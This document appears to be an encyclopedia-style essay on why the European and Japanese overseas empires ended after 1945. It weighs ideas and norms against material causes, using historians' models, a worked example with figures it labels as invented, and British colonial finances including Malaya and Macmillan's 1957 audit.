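# Ideas and material causes in explanations of the end of empire

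## The end of the European empires and the dispute over its causes

Decolonization is the replacement of colonial rule by formally sovereign states. Historians mostly use the word for the thirty years after 1945, when Europe's overseas empires in Asia, Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific broke up, though some writers extend it to the American revolutions of the eighteenth century or the dissolution of the Soviet Union. Historians broadly agree on what happened after 1945 but disagree about why. Some give most weight to nationalist movements and declining international tolerance of colonial rule. Others emphasize the cost of colonies, the damage of the Second World War, or the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

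In *Decolonization as Moment and Process*, Jansen and Osterhammel (2017) count about 644 million people living in colonies, protectorates and other dependencies in 1938, excluding the dominions, the self-governing British settler countries such as Canada and Australia. Britain had by far the largest empire, with territory on every continent. France ruled territory in Southeast Asia, North and West Africa, the Caribbean and Polynesia. The Netherlands held what is now Indonesia, Belgium the Congo, Portugal Angola and Mozambique, and Italy Libya. Spain had only remnants of its empire left. Japan also built an overseas empire, starting in 1895, and lost it all at once in 1945. Historians call the colonizing country the metropole.

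India and Pakistan became independent in August 1947, and Burma and Ceylon in 1948. The Dutch fought in Indonesia until 1949, and the French in Indochina from 1946 to 1954 and in Algeria from 1954 to 1962. In Africa the change came late and then very fast. Leaving aside white-ruled South Africa, Klose's *Decolonization and Revolution* counts three formally independent African states in 1945 (Egypt, Ethiopia and Liberia) and 27 in 1960. Kenya followed in 1963. Britain left Aden in 1967 and gave up its Gulf protectorates in 1971. The Portuguese empire, the oldest, was the last to end, in 1975.

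The number of colonies fell from 163 in 1913 to 68 in 1965 and 33 in 1995, while membership of the United Nations rose from 51 states in 1945 to 144 in 1975. These figures count territories rather than people, so Nauru counts the same as India, and they do not show how early some of the largest colonies became independent.

### Several questions inside one word

Jansen and Osterhammel think it naive to ask why overseas empires ended at all. They prefer narrower questions, such as why the process began when it did, why the metropole kept control of it in some places but not others, and why only some cases were bloody. That seems mostly right, since every empire ends sometime. But they also give a reason to keep a version of the broad question. When earlier empires fell, everyone concerned assumed that another would take over, an expectation that disappeared in the twentieth century. No liberation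 movement inside Japan's empire could challenge it before 1945, and American military power destroyed it. Force is enough to explain why Japanese rule in Korea ended, but less obviously enough to explain why Korea did not then become another country's colony.

After 1945 a number of colonial experts foresaw the end of colonial rule in Asia, but almost all of them believed it would last in Africa. Any explanation of decolonization must also account for its timing, including why these experts were proved so wrong about Africa within fifteen years.

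The violence of some withdrawals also needs its own explanation. The partition of India produced some 15 million refugees and expellees, while other colonies became independent peacefully, with a brass band, a change of flags and a gracious letter from the Queen. Britain's withdrawal from Kenya involved enormous violence, but its withdrawal from neighbouring territory, now Tanzania, went quite smoothly. Britain ruled both and left them at about the same time, so causes in London alone cannot explain the difference.

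Independent nation-states look like the natural successors to colonial rule only in hindsight. Leanza (2025), in *Postcolonial*, lists federal experiments that failed, including the West Indies Federation, the Central African Federation and the French Union of 1946 to 1958, which gave France's African subjects citizenship and seats in parliament. Many people who hated colonial rule were not asking for a state. Thomas and Thompson (2018), in *Rethinking Decolonization*, point out that many in French-speaking Africa wanted political inclusion, social rights and cultural respect, and thought they could get them within the structures of empire. They warn that reading history backwards from its known outcome sorts everyone into supporters and opponents of independence and overlooks the moderates.

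So the timing of an empire's end and the form of the states that follow can have different causes. An imperial power that has run out of money has a reason to leave, but its lack of money does not determine whether it leaves behind a federation, a kingdom or twelve republics. Ideas are a more plausible explanation for the form, though Leanza objects to the view that colonized peoples simply copied a European model. Anticolonial nationalists changed the model as they adopted it, for example by tying self-determination to freedom from economic domination by other states.

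In this dispute, a nationalist idea is the belief that a people forms a nation and should have its own state. A norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct, here the standard that colonial rule is illegitimate, which the UN General Assembly wrote into Resolution 1514 in 1960. A Swede could accept this norm without having a view on whether the Gold Coast was a nation. A material cause works through money, force, labour or strategic position. Material leverage is one such cause, the power of subjects to make colonial rule more difficult or expensive by withholding labour, taxes, soldiers or administrators, or by fighting. Subjects can exert leverage without a nationalist idea, as in a dock strike over wages, or express a nationalist idea without leverage, as in an exile's pamphlet.

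### Five models

Jansen and Osterhammel sort the existing explanations into five models. Few historians hold any of them in its pure form, but the models differ sharply over who decided the outcome.

In the transfer of power model, officials and politicians in the metropole made the decisions. Working with "moderate" local leaders, they carried out what had supposedly always been the purpose of colonial rule, to educate subject peoples and then release them. British writers gave this account its classic form, with a line running from Canada through South Asia to Africa. The model explains the end of empire mainly by the rulers' ideas. It fits the record badly. British and French elites did believe after 1945 that they could steer the process, and they expected it to take decades. But *Unfinished Decolonisation and Globalisation* (Hack, 2019) shows that British governments in those years were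 also enlarging their commitments. They sent out large numbers of officials to tax and develop the colonies, acquired Sarawak and North Borneo as colonies in 1946, and kept up peacetime conscription, all of which would be unusual for governments carrying out a plan to leave.

The national liberation model instead treats the colonized and their movements as the actors, and any reforming impulse in London or Paris as secondary or a way to defuse resistance. In this model, the nationalist idea supplies the goal and unites the followers, but the means range from negotiation to boycotts and armed struggle, and the last two exert material pressure. A movement's victory is therefore weak evidence for the power of its ideas alone. Thomas and Thompson add that nationalist mobilization was rarely as total, or as easy to identify at the time, as it appears in retrospect.

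In the neocolonialism model, which is Marxist in origin, big business controls the end of empire. Formal rule became obsolete once multinational corporations could make the same profits through local partners, without the expense of governing. The broader version of the model is less purely material. In it, the metropoles were trying to keep their influence in a world where nation-states had become normal, and to shield it from nationalist pressure and foreign scrutiny. Without that pressure and scrutiny, they would have had much less reason to change the arrangement.

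In the unburdening explanation, metropolitan elites again make the decision, this time by weighing costs and benefits. Colonies had become expensive, politically risky and of doubtful military use, voters at home were losing interest, and Europe looked like a better investment. Damage to the colonizer's reputation was another reason to leave. Such a calculation can include the effects of ideas without listing them separately. Ruling a colony hurts a government's reputation only where other people hold a norm against it, and anticolonial activism makes repression more expensive.

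In the world politics model, the causes of decolonization lay outside the empires. Two nuclear superpowers set the terms of international politics after 1945, and holding large territories no longer guaranteed great-power status. In the strong version of the model, decolonization was a minor episode in the Cold War. In the weaker version, the new order was a framework to which both colonial governments and liberation movements had to adjust. Even this model involves beliefs. Both superpowers professed support for self-determination, whatever they did in practice, and the prestige of owning colonies had always depended on others being impressed.

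In four of the five models, the colonized are not the main actors. The models are less opposed than they look, since they are strongest on different questions. A historian can use unburdening to explain why a government left in 1960 rather than 1980, and national liberation to explain why it faced the choice. All five should be treated with caution, however, because they took shape before about 1980, alongside the events or soon after, and mirror older theories of why Europeans had built empires. Someone who believes that Europeans took colonies for economic reasons tends to look for economic reasons why they gave them up.

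### Darwin's combination

In *The End of the British Empire*, the historian John Darwin asked whether Britain had become too weak in a world of superpowers, whether colonial nationalism had become overwhelming, or whether the British had decided that they no longer needed an empire and would do better in Europe. He argued that domestic, colonial and international causes interacted, and that the defeats of 1939 to 1942 set them off.

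As Hack explains, Darwin saw the empire as one part of a larger British system of world power that also included trade, finance, the navy and informal influence. In his view, the war damaged that system in four ways, and it never recovered. The war ended Britain's specially close relationship with the white dominions. It led to the loss of India, whose army and resources had been the system's second source of power. It turned Britain from the world's great creditor into a debtor, after consuming a quarter of the country's national wealth and diverting more than half its export trade into war production. Finally, the United States, the Soviet Union and nationalist China emerged from the war as major powers.

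A poorer Britain needed more raw materials and dollar-earning exports from its colonies, so its officials interfered in parts of daily life that earlier administrations had left alone. Inflation, economic controls and large numbers of returning soldiers gave nationalist politicians an audience. Colonial states had always ruled through intermediaries, the local chiefs, clerks, police, soldiers and politicians who did most of the governing. A more ambitious state needed more of their help just as they were demanding more in return. The British government made concessions, often early, hoping to trade formal control for lasting influence. The result was two upheavals it had not wanted, one in Asia from 1945 to 1948 and one in Africa from 1960 to 1964.

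This explains the timing well, and it shows how a material shock can make a decades-old idea effective. Darwin also gives norms a role. He describes a "global colonial order", lasting from roughly 1880 to 1960, that rested partly on the accepted view that "backward" societies had no claim to govern themselves.

Hack's main complaint is that colonial actors get too little weight. Darwin treats the growing demands of the intermediaries more as a consequence of British weakness than as a cause of it. Hack prefers to see the war as, to some extent, the final catalyst, added to a will and capacity for self-government that had already been growing. He also cites Ronald Robinson and Roger Louis's 1994 point that Canada, Australasia and South Africa got virtual independence before 1914, when Britain was at its strongest. An imperial power can therefore give up control without being weak. The precedent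 is limited, because Britain was handing power to white settlers and not to people it regarded as inferior, but it still counts against explaining the end of empire by British decline alone.

Klose reports that a model like Darwin's, in which metropolitan, colonial and international causes interact, has steadily gained support. The model is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether any one of these sets of causes was necessary, or would have been sufficient on its own.

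### From causes to consequences

Most historians stopped arguing over the relative weight of the causes, largely without settling the question. Since the 1980s, according to Jansen and Osterhammel, research has refined and combined the five models and added hardly any new ones, while interest has moved from causes to effects. Distance in time was one reason. Writers in the 1960s wanted to know why colonial rule had ended. Fifty years on, it was plain that poverty, dependence and colonial habits of thought had outlasted it, and postcolonial studies grew out of that observation. Cultural historians had aims other than explaining the collapse. Darwin (2015), in *Last Days of Empire*, also points to new sources, the fall of the Soviet Union, a public more alert to human rights and political violence, and the practical interest of governments that kept intervening abroad and then needed an exit.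 Thomas and Thompson's handbook explicitly adopted the shift, aiming to explain how decolonization happened and with what results, as well as when and why.

Martin Thomas's *The End of Empires and a World Remade* (2024) examines the dispute on the largest scale yet, from the First World War to the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Unfinished Revolutions* (Anushree, 2025) describes its geographical range as stretching from the Caribbean to the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Thomas denies that the Second World War was the catalyst, because the empires had begun to disintegrate decades earlier and because in much of Asia the fighting continued after 1945 as colonial wars. He argues that the empires were brought down by their opponents rather than dismantled by the metropoles on their own terms. The opponents succeeded partly because colonial wars badly damaged imperial budgets and reputations, until the imperial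 powers had more to gain from finding partners to show them the way out than from staying.

Eva-Maria Muschik, in a review that Palen (2025) reposted in *The End of Empires and a World Remade*, admires Thomas's treatment of violence but is much less happy with his treatment of causes. He lists political economy, anticolonial opposition and claims to rights, the two world wars, partitions, violence and the vulnerability of civilians. He says historians must separate major factors from minor ones but does not say which are which. Several overlap, since the economic troubles came largely from the wars, and partition looks more like an effect than a cause. Muschik fairly asks whether causes can be weighed for the global process at all, or only colony by colony, and the book's size makes her question more pressing.

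Thomas is more definite about ideas. He told Princeton Ideas in *Martin Thomas on 'The End of Empires and a World Remade'* (2024) that for most people who lived under empire, opposing it was "more visceral than ideological". Colonial rule was unfair and often cruel, and people needed no theory of the nation to resent it. In a lecture summary, *A World Remade by Decolonisation?* (2025), Thomas concludes from this that anticolonialism united people against something indefensible without committing them to any particular national form. If so, the nationalist idea mattered less for starting resistance than for organizing it and deciding its demands. The norm had a different use, which was to shame imperialism before a world audience. Thomas and Thompson call this the "moral disarmament" of imperialism and describe it as the weapon of those who could not win by arms. It depended on listeners who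 could make a colonial government pay attention.

The relative weight of these causes matters beyond history because it bears on what a subject people needs to recover its freedom. Some now ask the same question about people ruled with the help of advanced AI.

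## How ideas or material pressure could end colonial rule

A theory can describe how a belief or a shortage of money could have ended colonial rule, so that historians know what to look for in the records, but no theory can establish why Britain left Kenya in 1963. Political scientists debated such mechanisms for much of the 1990s, mostly with trade policy and diplomacy in mind. According to Campbell (2002), idealists and materialists in an older debate had assumed that either ideas or interests shaped policy, but not both. Later writers dropped that assumption, which made their theories more plausible but harder to test.

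### What ideas could do

In their 1993 volume *Ideas and Foreign Policy*, the American political scientists Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane listed three ways ideas could affect policy. John Ruggie summarizes this much-used list in *What Makes the World Hang Together*. Goldstein and Keohane were answering a strict rationalist position, which holds that ideas hardly matter because people already foresee the results of their actions, or because the only people who succeed are those who behave as if they did.

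An idea can serve as a road map that people use to work out what they want or how to get it. A farmer who resents a colonial tax might want a lower tax, a different chief or a seat for his district in the legislature. The nationalist idea connects the tax to foreign rule and makes an independent state the remedy. If ideas worked like this, historians should find that demands changed after the idea arrived, even where grievances stayed much the same.

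Ideas can also be focal points, which help people settle on the same outcome when several would suit them about equally well. For example, there were countless ways to divide up West Africa after the French and British left. Jansen and Osterhammel note in *Decolonization as Moment and Process* that the American republics had supplied a conservative reading of self-determination, which left most colonial borders where they were. People can agree more easily on a line they all know than on a fairer one that nobody has drawn. Such a focal point helps to explain what replaced an empire but does little to explain why the empire ended.

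Finally, an idea built into an institution can keep shaping policy after its authors have died or lost interest. By the 1950s international law had a standard form of statehood, with a territory, constitution, government, flag and anthem, and the United Nations admitted the states that had these. Politicians in a colony could seek statehood in this established form, while those who wanted shared sovereignty with France had to invent an arrangement and persuade everyone else to recognize it.

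Goldstein and Keohane also distinguish world views, which are bound up with people's sense of who they are, from principled beliefs about right and wrong and causal beliefs about cause and effect. Belief in racial hierarchy was part of a world view, while the norm against colonial rule is a principled belief. The beliefs that colonies enrich the ruling country and that a boycott will make it leave are both causal. Causal beliefs make it harder to separate ideas from material causes, since a minister who stops believing in the value of colonies after reading the trade figures has changed his mind for a material reason.

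Ruggie objects that Goldstein and Keohane then set world views aside. They assume that people's identities and wants are already fixed and that people use ideas mainly as tools. Leaving out world views may matter little in a study of tariffs, but it matters a lot in a study of empire, because whether a British voter thinks of Nigeria as a possession affects whether its independence feels like a loss at all. Neta Crawford's theory of ethical argument deals with changes in such views.

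### Krasner's objection

Stephen Krasner, who contributed a chapter to the same volume, disputed much of its premise. Jacobsen (1995), in *Much Ado About Ideas*, quotes his view that ideas "legitimated political practices that were already facts on the ground". He argued that people used ideas, among other instruments, to promote ordinary interests, and that ideas affected political behaviour only once institutions embodied them. His example was the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, the conventional starting point of the system of sovereign states. In his reading, which E-International Relations' *Contending Dialectics* follows, the treaties suited the victors, France and Sweden, and codified existing practices more than they created new ones.

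In a Krasner-style account of decolonization, the United Nations declared colonial rule illegitimate when it was ending anyway. The General Assembly passed Resolution 1514 in December 1960. Well over a dozen new states had joined the United Nations that year, and the metropoles had let them go before the resolution passed. Krasner's 1999 book on sovereignty makes the general argument that where actors hold different norms, "clubs can always be trump". *Stephen Krasner* (Keohane 2010) treats this line as the core of his realism.

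Keohane, who edited the 1993 volume, explains why the dispute is so hard to settle. Once a norm is popular, leaders who care nothing for it copy the language of those who do, so their speeches are poor evidence of motive. Action that requires sacrifice is better evidence. In 1816 a British fleet bombarded Algiers to suppress piracy and the enslavement of Europeans. More than a hundred men died and over six hundred were wounded, a higher proportion of those engaged than at Trafalgar. British shipping was not in serious danger and Britain wanted no territory there. It did want other European governments to help end the African slave trade, and feared being accused of double standards. That diplomacy had a moral aim, even if it could also be described as serving an interest.

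In *Defending the National Interest* (1978), Krasner argued that most states must follow their interests, but that a state with overwhelming resources can pursue a vision of how the world should be. Keohane thinks Krasner seemed to retract this exception in his next book. If the 1978 argument is right, American ideas should have mattered more after 1945 than those of an indebted Britain.

Reviewing the literature on economic policy, Jacobsen concludes that ideas and interests are intertwined, and that the bolder thesis, that ideas have a force independent of all interests, is "misconceived and unproved". Interests are probably easier to identify in economic policy than in most of politics. He does mention the Holocaust in a note as a case in which racial ideology overrode economic sense and diverted resources from the war. He also quotes Max Weber's compromise, that interests drive people's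 actions but ideas, like railway switchmen, have often determined the track. Applied to decolonization, this would mean that interests determined the timing and ideas the form, which is sensible but only a guess.

### Ruling through other people

The historian Ronald Robinson's central question was how so few Europeans governed so many people, which Krasner and his opponents said little about. In 1972 he asked how "a handful of European pro-consuls" had managed the societies of Africa and Asia, and how "comparatively small, nationalist elites persuaded them to leave". In *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues restate his answer to both questions, which was that intermediaries helped to create the empires, then to preserve them, and eventually to dissolve them. Robinson called these intermediaries collaborators, a word Bührer and colleagues mostly avoid because in French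 and German it recalls those who worked with the Nazi occupiers.

In this theory, no metropole could send out enough governors, soldiers and tax collectors to run its colonies directly, so its officials made bargains with local intermediaries. A chief might collect taxes and supply labour in return for keeping his office and having the support of colonial troops against a rival. Hack explains that Robinson held that the empire consisted largely of such bargains, so its survival depended on keeping them viable. When intermediaries stopped cooperating, the government had to offer better terms, recruit other people or resort to force, which the bargains had allowed it to use sparingly.

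Robinson's co-author Jack Gallagher argued that this arrangement could undermine itself. In India the colonial government interfered more to raise revenue, promote development and win new helpers, and its subjects organized in response, first locally, then by province, then nationally. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, grew between the wars as a ramshackle coalition linking local and provincial power brokers. The British answered with the constitutional reforms of 1919 and 1935, which drew Indian politicians towards provincial office but left finance and the army in British hands. This worked for a time, since a government that loses one set of intermediaries can sometimes win over another by conceding more.

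According to Bührer and colleagues, one of the main causes of decolonization was that colonial states replaced chiefs with bureaucracies in the late nineteenth century and then lost touch with their subjects. It is hard to explain decolonization in 1960 this way, because the change came two generations earlier.

Intermediaries served for many reasons, often including coercion. When cooperation failed, colonial states usually tried to enforce it violently, so the declarations of consent they collected from local leaders are unreliable. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had worked for the Mughal and Bengal governments, offered his services to the British in the 1770s, although he described how the East India Company was draining Bengal of its wealth and did not believe that the British would ever understand the country. People could also desert an empire without believing in the nation. A police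 inspector's resignation would deprive the colonial government of an officer whether he had come to think colonial rule was wrong or expected the nationalists to win and wanted to keep his pension.

Shared ideas can help people coordinate their use of material leverage. An inspector who resigns alone loses his salary and changes nothing, but if most of the force resigns in the same month, the government is in serious trouble. Each officer therefore needs some idea of what the others will do. A shared nationalist programme or a strike date can provide it, even for people who find the programme silly, as long as they think others will act on it. Keohane similarly concedes, on behalf of rationalists, that norms can matter to self-interested people because they create the common knowledge that coordination depends on.

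Robinson's theory risks circularity. If historians infer that an empire had enough intermediaries because it survived, or ran out of them because it fell, no evidence could count against the theory. To test it, a historian would have to find resignations, unpaid taxes or desertions that came before the metropole's decision to withdraw.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a government adds up each year what a colony brings in and what it costs. The figures here are invented and in millions of pounds. The colony is worth 100 in trade, revenue and military use. Administration costs 40. Repression costs 2 for each percentage point of adults who join protests, so in a quiet year, when 5 percent join, it costs 10. Foreign penalties, such as withheld loans, cost 5, and the government values the trouble caused by opposition at home at another 5. The costs total 60, which is less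 than the colony is worth, so the government stays.

Then a nationalist idea spreads and participation in protest rises to 30 percent. Repression now costs 60, which brings the total cost to 110. The minister correctly tells the cabinet that the colony costs more than it is worth, and the government leaves. A historian who had only the cabinet minutes would see the financial reason for leaving but not the nationalist idea that raised the cost.

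If participation stays at 5 percent but a war doubles the price of soldiers and officials, administration costs 80, repression costs 20, and the total is again 110. The government leaves for the same stated reason, although no more people are protesting than before.

The intermediaries can produce the same result. Suppose local officials account for 10 of the 40 spent on administration, they all resign, and their European replacements cost six times as much. Spending on administration rises to 90 and the total to 110.

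| Situation (invented figures; benefit always 100) | Administration | Repression | Foreign penalties and home opposition | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year, 5% protest | 40 | 10 | 10 | 60 | Stay |
| Idea spreads, 30% protest | 40 | 60 | 10 | 110 | Leave |
| War doubles prices | 80 | 20 | 10 | 110 | Leave |
| Local officials resign | 90 | 10 | 10 | 110 | Leave |
| Smaller war, prices up by half | 60 | 15 | 10 | 85 | Stay |
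| Idea spreads less, 12% protest | 40 | 24 | 10 | 74 | Stay |
| Smaller war and 12% protest | 60 | 36 | 10 | 106 | Leave |

The last three rows are probably closer to real decolonization. The smaller war adds 25 to the cost of a quiet year and the weaker idea adds 14, and neither alone is enough to make the government leave. Together they add 46, which is 7 more than their sum, because there are more protesters and each one costs more to repress. There is no way to divide that 7 between the war and the idea. *The Causal Effects of Ideas on Policies* (Yee 1996) draws on the methodologists Margaret Marini and Burton Singer to make the general point that social causes often produce an effect only in combination, so it may be a mistake to measure one by subtracting the others.

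The norm against colonial rule affects the government's decision through foreign penalties and opposition at home. For these alone to make the government leave, they would have to rise from 10 to more than 50, which is a large increase for disapproval to produce. But a rise to 30 would be enough to reduce the share of adults the movement needs to protest from just over 25 percent to just over 15 percent.

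Real governments did not weigh costs and benefits this simply. Leaving has costs too, such as compensating settlers and paying pensions, and part of the benefit of keeping a colony was prestige. A government can also offer concessions before it offers independence. Erik Gartzke and Dominic Rohner have developed a fuller economic theory of why states take colonies and give them up, but the simple version is enough to show that "they left because of cost" and "they left because of nationalism" can both be true. The strongest evidence against Krasner would be a government that gave up a colony it could have kept cheaply and at a profit, because its members or voters thought that keeping it was wrong.

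### Four meanings of "decisive"

Historians who call a cause decisive may be making any of several claims, and the evidence that would refute them differs.

A cause is necessary if colonial rule would have continued without it. A single colony that became free without the cause is enough to refute a general claim that the cause was necessary. In the table, the nationalist idea is necessary in the last row and irrelevant in the row where war doubles prices.

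A cause is sufficient if it ends colonial rule wherever it is present, so a colony that had the cause and stayed a colony is evidence against its sufficiency. In Madagascar, a major uprising began in 1947, when France was still recovering from defeat and occupation. The French put it down with great brutality, and Madagascar became independent only in 1960. Armed revolt and a weakened colonial power were therefore not sufficient, even together.

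A cause sets the timing of the end of colonial rule if the end would have come at a substantially different date without it. A claim about timing needs a number to be testable, as in "the war brought independence forward by decades", because "the war accelerated independence" is nearly impossible to refute. A cause sets the form if something else would have followed colonial rule without it, such as a federation, annexation by a neighbour or a new foreign ruler. To judge this, historians need to know which alternatives people at the time took seriously and why they dropped them.

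Ideas are at a disadvantage in all four tests. Jacobs (2013) points out that they are unusually hard to measure, often vary together with other plausible causes, and exert much of their influence where a historian cannot observe it. After 1945 the norm against colonialism grew stronger while the metropoles were short of money and two anticolonial superpowers dominated world politics, so a correlation between the norm and independence would prove little. Yee recommends looking instead for the mechanism by which the belief led to the decision.

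### The Japanese Empire

Japan's empire resembled the European ones in its dependence on a navy and maritime trade, and its officials copied many West European methods. But it ended with the American victory in 1945, without the long period of resistance and political mobilization that preceded independence in India. The defeat left the Japanese government no chance even to decide on a retreat.

Japan's case shows that colonial rule can end without a liberation movement able to threaten the ruler, a mass withdrawal of intermediaries, or a cabinet's decision that the colony no longer pays. Total military defeat was sufficient, and it set the timing almost to the week. It is unclear how far this lesson extends, since Britain was on the winning side of the war and still gave up India two years later.

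Japan's defeat does not explain why the victors treated Korea and Taiwan differently from Germany's colonies a generation earlier. Germany also lost its colonies through defeat, in the First World War, but the victors shared them out as mandates, territories that they governed under the supervision of the League of Nations. Japan itself received Germany's Pacific islands north of the equator. At Cairo in 1943, however, the United States, Britain and China declared that Korea should in due course be independent and that Taiwan should go to China.

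Taiwan did pass to another power, but the Chinese government presented this as recovering territory that Japan had taken in 1895, and most other governments accepted that description. A norm against alien rule applies only once people agree on who is alien, and Jansen and Osterhammel remark that Resolution 1514 left that question open.

The norm was also weaker in 1945 than it later became, and it did not stop the Dutch and the French from fighting for their Asian colonies. The United States took over the Pacific islands that Japan had taken from Germany. It wanted them for strategic reasons, and nobody was in a position to object. An earlier power might simply have annexed them, but the United States held them as a United Nations trust territory, with a formal duty to promote self-government or independence. Krasner could call that camouflage for annexation, but most of the islands did eventually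 become self-governing states. The last was Palau in 1994, when the Cold War was over and the islands were worth less to Washington.

Japan did not try to get its colonies back either. At first the American occupation made that impossible. Later Japan was rich enough to rearm on a large scale, but Ruggie cites Thomas Berger's argument that by then antimilitarism had become part of how the Japanese understood their nation. If Berger is right, a material constraint produced an idea that lasted after the constraint had loosened.

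The Korean case has a good material explanation. Soviet troops occupied the north and American troops the south, and neither government would let the other have the whole peninsula. The United States also preferred military bases and temporary occupations to formal rule. But rivalry alone could just as well have produced two colonies, since European rivals had divided most of Africa into colonies in the 1880s and 1890s. In 1948 Korea instead became two states, each claiming to be the legitimate government of all Koreans. A follower of Krasner would answer that a friendly government was cheaper to maintain than a colony. That is probably true, but a colony would have been expensive by then partly because Koreans would have resisted it and other countries would have condemned it.

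## Accounts of what colonies cost and earned

The simplest material explanation of decolonization is that colonies stopped being profitable. For this to be true, the balance between a colony's earnings and costs must have worsened, and the imperial government must have noticed and left for that reason. Economic historians have concentrated on the balance, which is difficult to calculate.

### What goes into the account

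Accounts of what colonies earned usually start with trade shares, which don't measure how much a country gained by keeping its empire. The French empire took about two-fifths of French exports in the early 1950s. But if a French mill could have sold its colonial exports of cloth in Germany for slightly less, the empire was worth only the difference to the mill. If Algerians would have kept buying the cloth after independence, the mill gained nothing from French rule in Algeria.

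Another approach is to compare what investors earned in the colonies with what they could have earned elsewhere, and then set the gains against what taxpayers spent on defence. Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback did this for Britain before 1914, as did Patrick O'Brien. *Colonialism on the Cheap* (Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues, 2024) reports that both studies found a heavy military burden on ordinary British taxpayers, for the benefit of the gentry and some London businessmen. Paul Kennedy and Avner Offer replied that the burden was overstated. A cruiser at Singapore guarded Malaya, Australia and much trade that Britain would have had without colonies, and no accounting rule determines how much of the cruiser's cost to charge to Malaya.

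Subsidies are easier to measure, though measuring them also takes some judgement. After 1945 the French government lent money to its North and West African colonies at 1.5 to 3 percent while it was itself borrowing at 4.5 to 5.5 percent. Cogneau and colleagues count the difference in interest as aid. They also assume that Algeria and West Africa never repaid the debt they still owed at independence, which makes their figure for French aid an upper limit.

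An account between two treasuries leaves out most of the people involved, because it omits the land that settlers took and the taxes and conscripts that France took from its subjects. In 1925 Europeans made up 9 percent of the population of French North Africa and received 49 percent of its income. *Measuring extractive institutions*, an article on prices in French Africa, finds that African producers got only a small fraction of what a competitive market would have paid them. A colony could therefore lose money for French taxpayers but make money for settlers and trading companies, who had good reason to lobby to keep the colony.

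### Dollars for the sterling area

After 1945, some colonies were most valuable to Britain for the American dollars they earned. Britain needed food and machinery from the United States and could not sell enough there to pay for them. Avaro (2021) describes the sterling area as a monetary zone, dating from 1939, whose members fixed their exchange rates against the pound. It covered most of the Commonwealth and empire, including newly independent former colonies.

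When an American tyre company bought Malayan rubber, its dollars went into a common reserve in London and Malaya received pounds. Britain limited how many dollars each colony could spend, so the colony's pounds piled up in British banks and government securities. These sterling balances were in effect loans from the colony to Britain. In the Gold Coast, a government marketing board bought the cocoa crop, paid farmers less than the world price when prices were high, and kept much of the surplus in London, so the farmers were in effect lending money to Britain without having been asked. In 1948 Malaya's dollar surplus was about $170 million and the Gold Coast's about $47 million. Britain's wartime debt to India was also in sterling, but it was owed for past supplies, whereas rubber, tin and cocoa brought in new dollars every year.

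This arrangement became less valuable during the 1950s. Rubber and tin prices fell from their Korean War peak, European industry recovered, and the general dollar shortage eased. Britain also moved towards letting foreigners freely exchange pounds for dollars, and achieved this convertibility in December 1958. After that, controlling a colony's dollars mattered less, and its sterling balance began to look like a liability because the colony might withdraw it. Gerold Krozewski and Allister Hinds both treat convertibility as a turning point in Britain's relations with its colonies.

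Sutton (2016), in *British Imperialism and the Political Economy of Malayan Independence*, disputes this. The Suez crisis of 1956 cut Britain's dollar reserves from £137 million to £47 million in about four months. That December Sir Robert Scott, Britain's Commissioner-General in South East Asia, told the Colonial Secretary that Malaya earned at least a quarter of the sterling area's dollars, and that aid to protect such a source was "cheap at almost any price". Malayan ministers asked for a £100 million development grant and got a package of nearly £37 million, much of it for fighting the communist insurgency. Malaya became independent on 31 August 1957. A little over a month later the Chancellor told the cabinet that Britain had lost £185 million of reserves in two months and was still close to economic disaster.

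Britain gave up Malaya, its best dollar earner, in the middle of a currency crisis. Malaya is a clear counterexample to the claim that colonies became independent once they had stopped earning money.

Britain kept the benefit of Malaya's dollar earnings after independence because Malayan ministers had agreed, at talks in early 1956, to stay in the sterling area. Membership gave Malaya a stable currency and a chance to borrow in London. Malaya's government took control of its own dollar spending but promised to follow the area's common policy. For the British government, the alternative to a friendly independent Malaya was a colony whose politicians had been refused independence and whose insurgents could still claim to be fighting colonial rule, which was their best argument. Independence was cheaper than continued rule, but only because Malayans were demanding it.

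### Macmillan's profit and loss account

Harold Macmillan moved from the Treasury to the premiership in January 1957 and almost at once asked for "something like a profit and loss account for each of our Colonial possessions". *Future Constitutional Development in the Colonies* (2022) quotes his minute at length. The request also covered nationalism, because he wanted officials to weigh political and strategic considerations and to tell him which territories would demand independence so insistently that Britain could not refuse.

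The public had few figures on what the colonies cost and earned. In November 1957 John Profumo, a junior colonial minister, told the House of Commons that net British government spending on the colonies in 1956–57 was £47.3 million. This was about 0.2 percent of national income. Colonial governments had raised another £9.75 million in loans on the London market. Profumo added that the cost of administration "cannot be isolated" (Hansard, 1957). The Treasury had not published a balance of payments for the colonies separate from the rest of the sterling area until that year, and in May the Chancellor had declined to give the sterling holdings of individual territories. Ministers had more information, but voters and backbench MPs had no way to check whether a colony such as Nigeria was a burden or highly profitable.

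Officials finished the review in about seven months. They found that the colonies raised five-sixths of their own development money through local taxes and loans, and spent much of it on British goods and experts. They judged that the economic considerations "tend to be evenly matched" and were unlikely to decide whether a territory should become independent. They warned that Britain would do more economic harm by selfishly holding on to a country that was ready for independence than by parting on friendly terms, as it had with Ghana and Malaya.

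The same officials opposed hurrying independence, for political reasons. Norman Brook, the Cabinet Secretary, feared it would create weak, poor states that would embarrass Britain and tempt its enemies. According to the review, only Nigeria, the West Indies Federation, the Central African Federation and perhaps Singapore, if it joined Malaya, were likely to become independent within ten years.

Officials rebuffed Macmillan's initiative, and any hopes he had of going faster had to wait about two years, write Hyam and Louis (2000), who edited the documents in *The Conservative Government and the End of Empire, 1957-1964*. The documents are evidence against the popular story, retold in Moheeputh's *Independence Revisited*, that Macmillan read the grim accounts and exclaimed that the colonies should have their independence. After he won the election of October 1959, colonies became independent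 very quickly. By the end of 1963 Cyprus, Sierra Leone, Tanganyika, Uganda, Kenya and Zanzibar were all independent, though none had been on the 1957 list. No change in the accounts was large enough to explain this. Kenya had become cheaper to hold, since the army had broken the Mau Mau rising by the end of 1956.

In a 1997 essay on the audit, the economic historian A. G. Hopkins gives economics a larger role than the verdict of "evenly matched" seems to allow. He sets the audit within the longer history of the sterling area. Ten years before the audit, nobody in the Treasury would have called the balance even, because Britain badly needed colonial dollars. By 1957 British trade and finance were turning towards Europe and North America, and officials could consider independence without expecting serious damage. On this reading, the verdict removed a reason for staying but gave Britain little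 reason to leave.

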